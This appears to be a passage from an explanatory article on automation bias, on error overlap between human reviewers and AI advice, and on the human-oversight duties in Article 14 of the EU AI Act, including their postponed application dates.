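The tree accepts an answer as soon as the first person and the AI agree, so it can't catch an error they share. Suppose the person is wrong on 30 of 100 cases and the AI on 20. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on about 6. If they are both wrong on 15, the tree accepts those 15 wrong answers without asking a second person. They are then both right on 65 cases and disagree on the other 20. If the second person gets 70% of those 20 right, the tree gets 65 + 14 = 79 of the 100 cases right, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

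In the data from Berger and colleagues, the AI's errors were apparently concentrated on cases that people also found hard. The averages imply that the first person and the AI were both wrong in about 10% of cases, compared with about 7% if their errors had been independent. Part of that excess may come from combining ten different tasks. But the second person also rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, although people were right on about 69% of cases overall.

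Ordinary advice has the same weakness, since people rarely reconsider an answer when the AI agrees with it. They can also mistake the AI's opinion for independent confirmation of their own, as the radiologists did. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who makes this mistake. If the AI is weak and mostly repeats what she already knows, trusting it more makes her decisions worse, because she counts the same evidence twice. More trust in a strong AI helps her use what it adds.

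A warning that lowers trust would therefore help a worker with a weak AI and harm a worker with a strong one, even if each AI's errors overlap with the worker's own to the same extent. The tree avoids counting the same evidence twice when the worker and the AI disagree, but a worker who uses it still takes agreement as proof. An organisation could at least estimate how common shared errors are by having a second person check a random sample of the cases where the worker and the AI agree, provided that the second person doesn't make the same mistakes.

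### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Under Article 14, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically. Providers must also enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

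These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

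The experiments on warnings give little reason to expect that a training session or an on-screen message would be enough for a provider to meet the requirement on automation bias. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice. On average, those participants estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. Participants with the AI still accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations, on samples that people without it almost always classified correctly.

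However, these warnings and the Paderborn instruction told people only that the AI could make mistakes, whereas under Article 14 of the Act, overseers should be aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. A reviewer who knows that she tends to approve things too quickly might respond differently from one who knows only that the software is imperfect. To test this, researchers would have to tell some reviewers about automation bias and others nothing, use an AI that is usually right, and count both the right recommendations each group rejects and the wrong ones it accepts.

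Article 14 requires more than awareness for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Like the confirmation tree, this rule uses a second person, but the Act does not require either person to judge the case before seeing the AI's answer.
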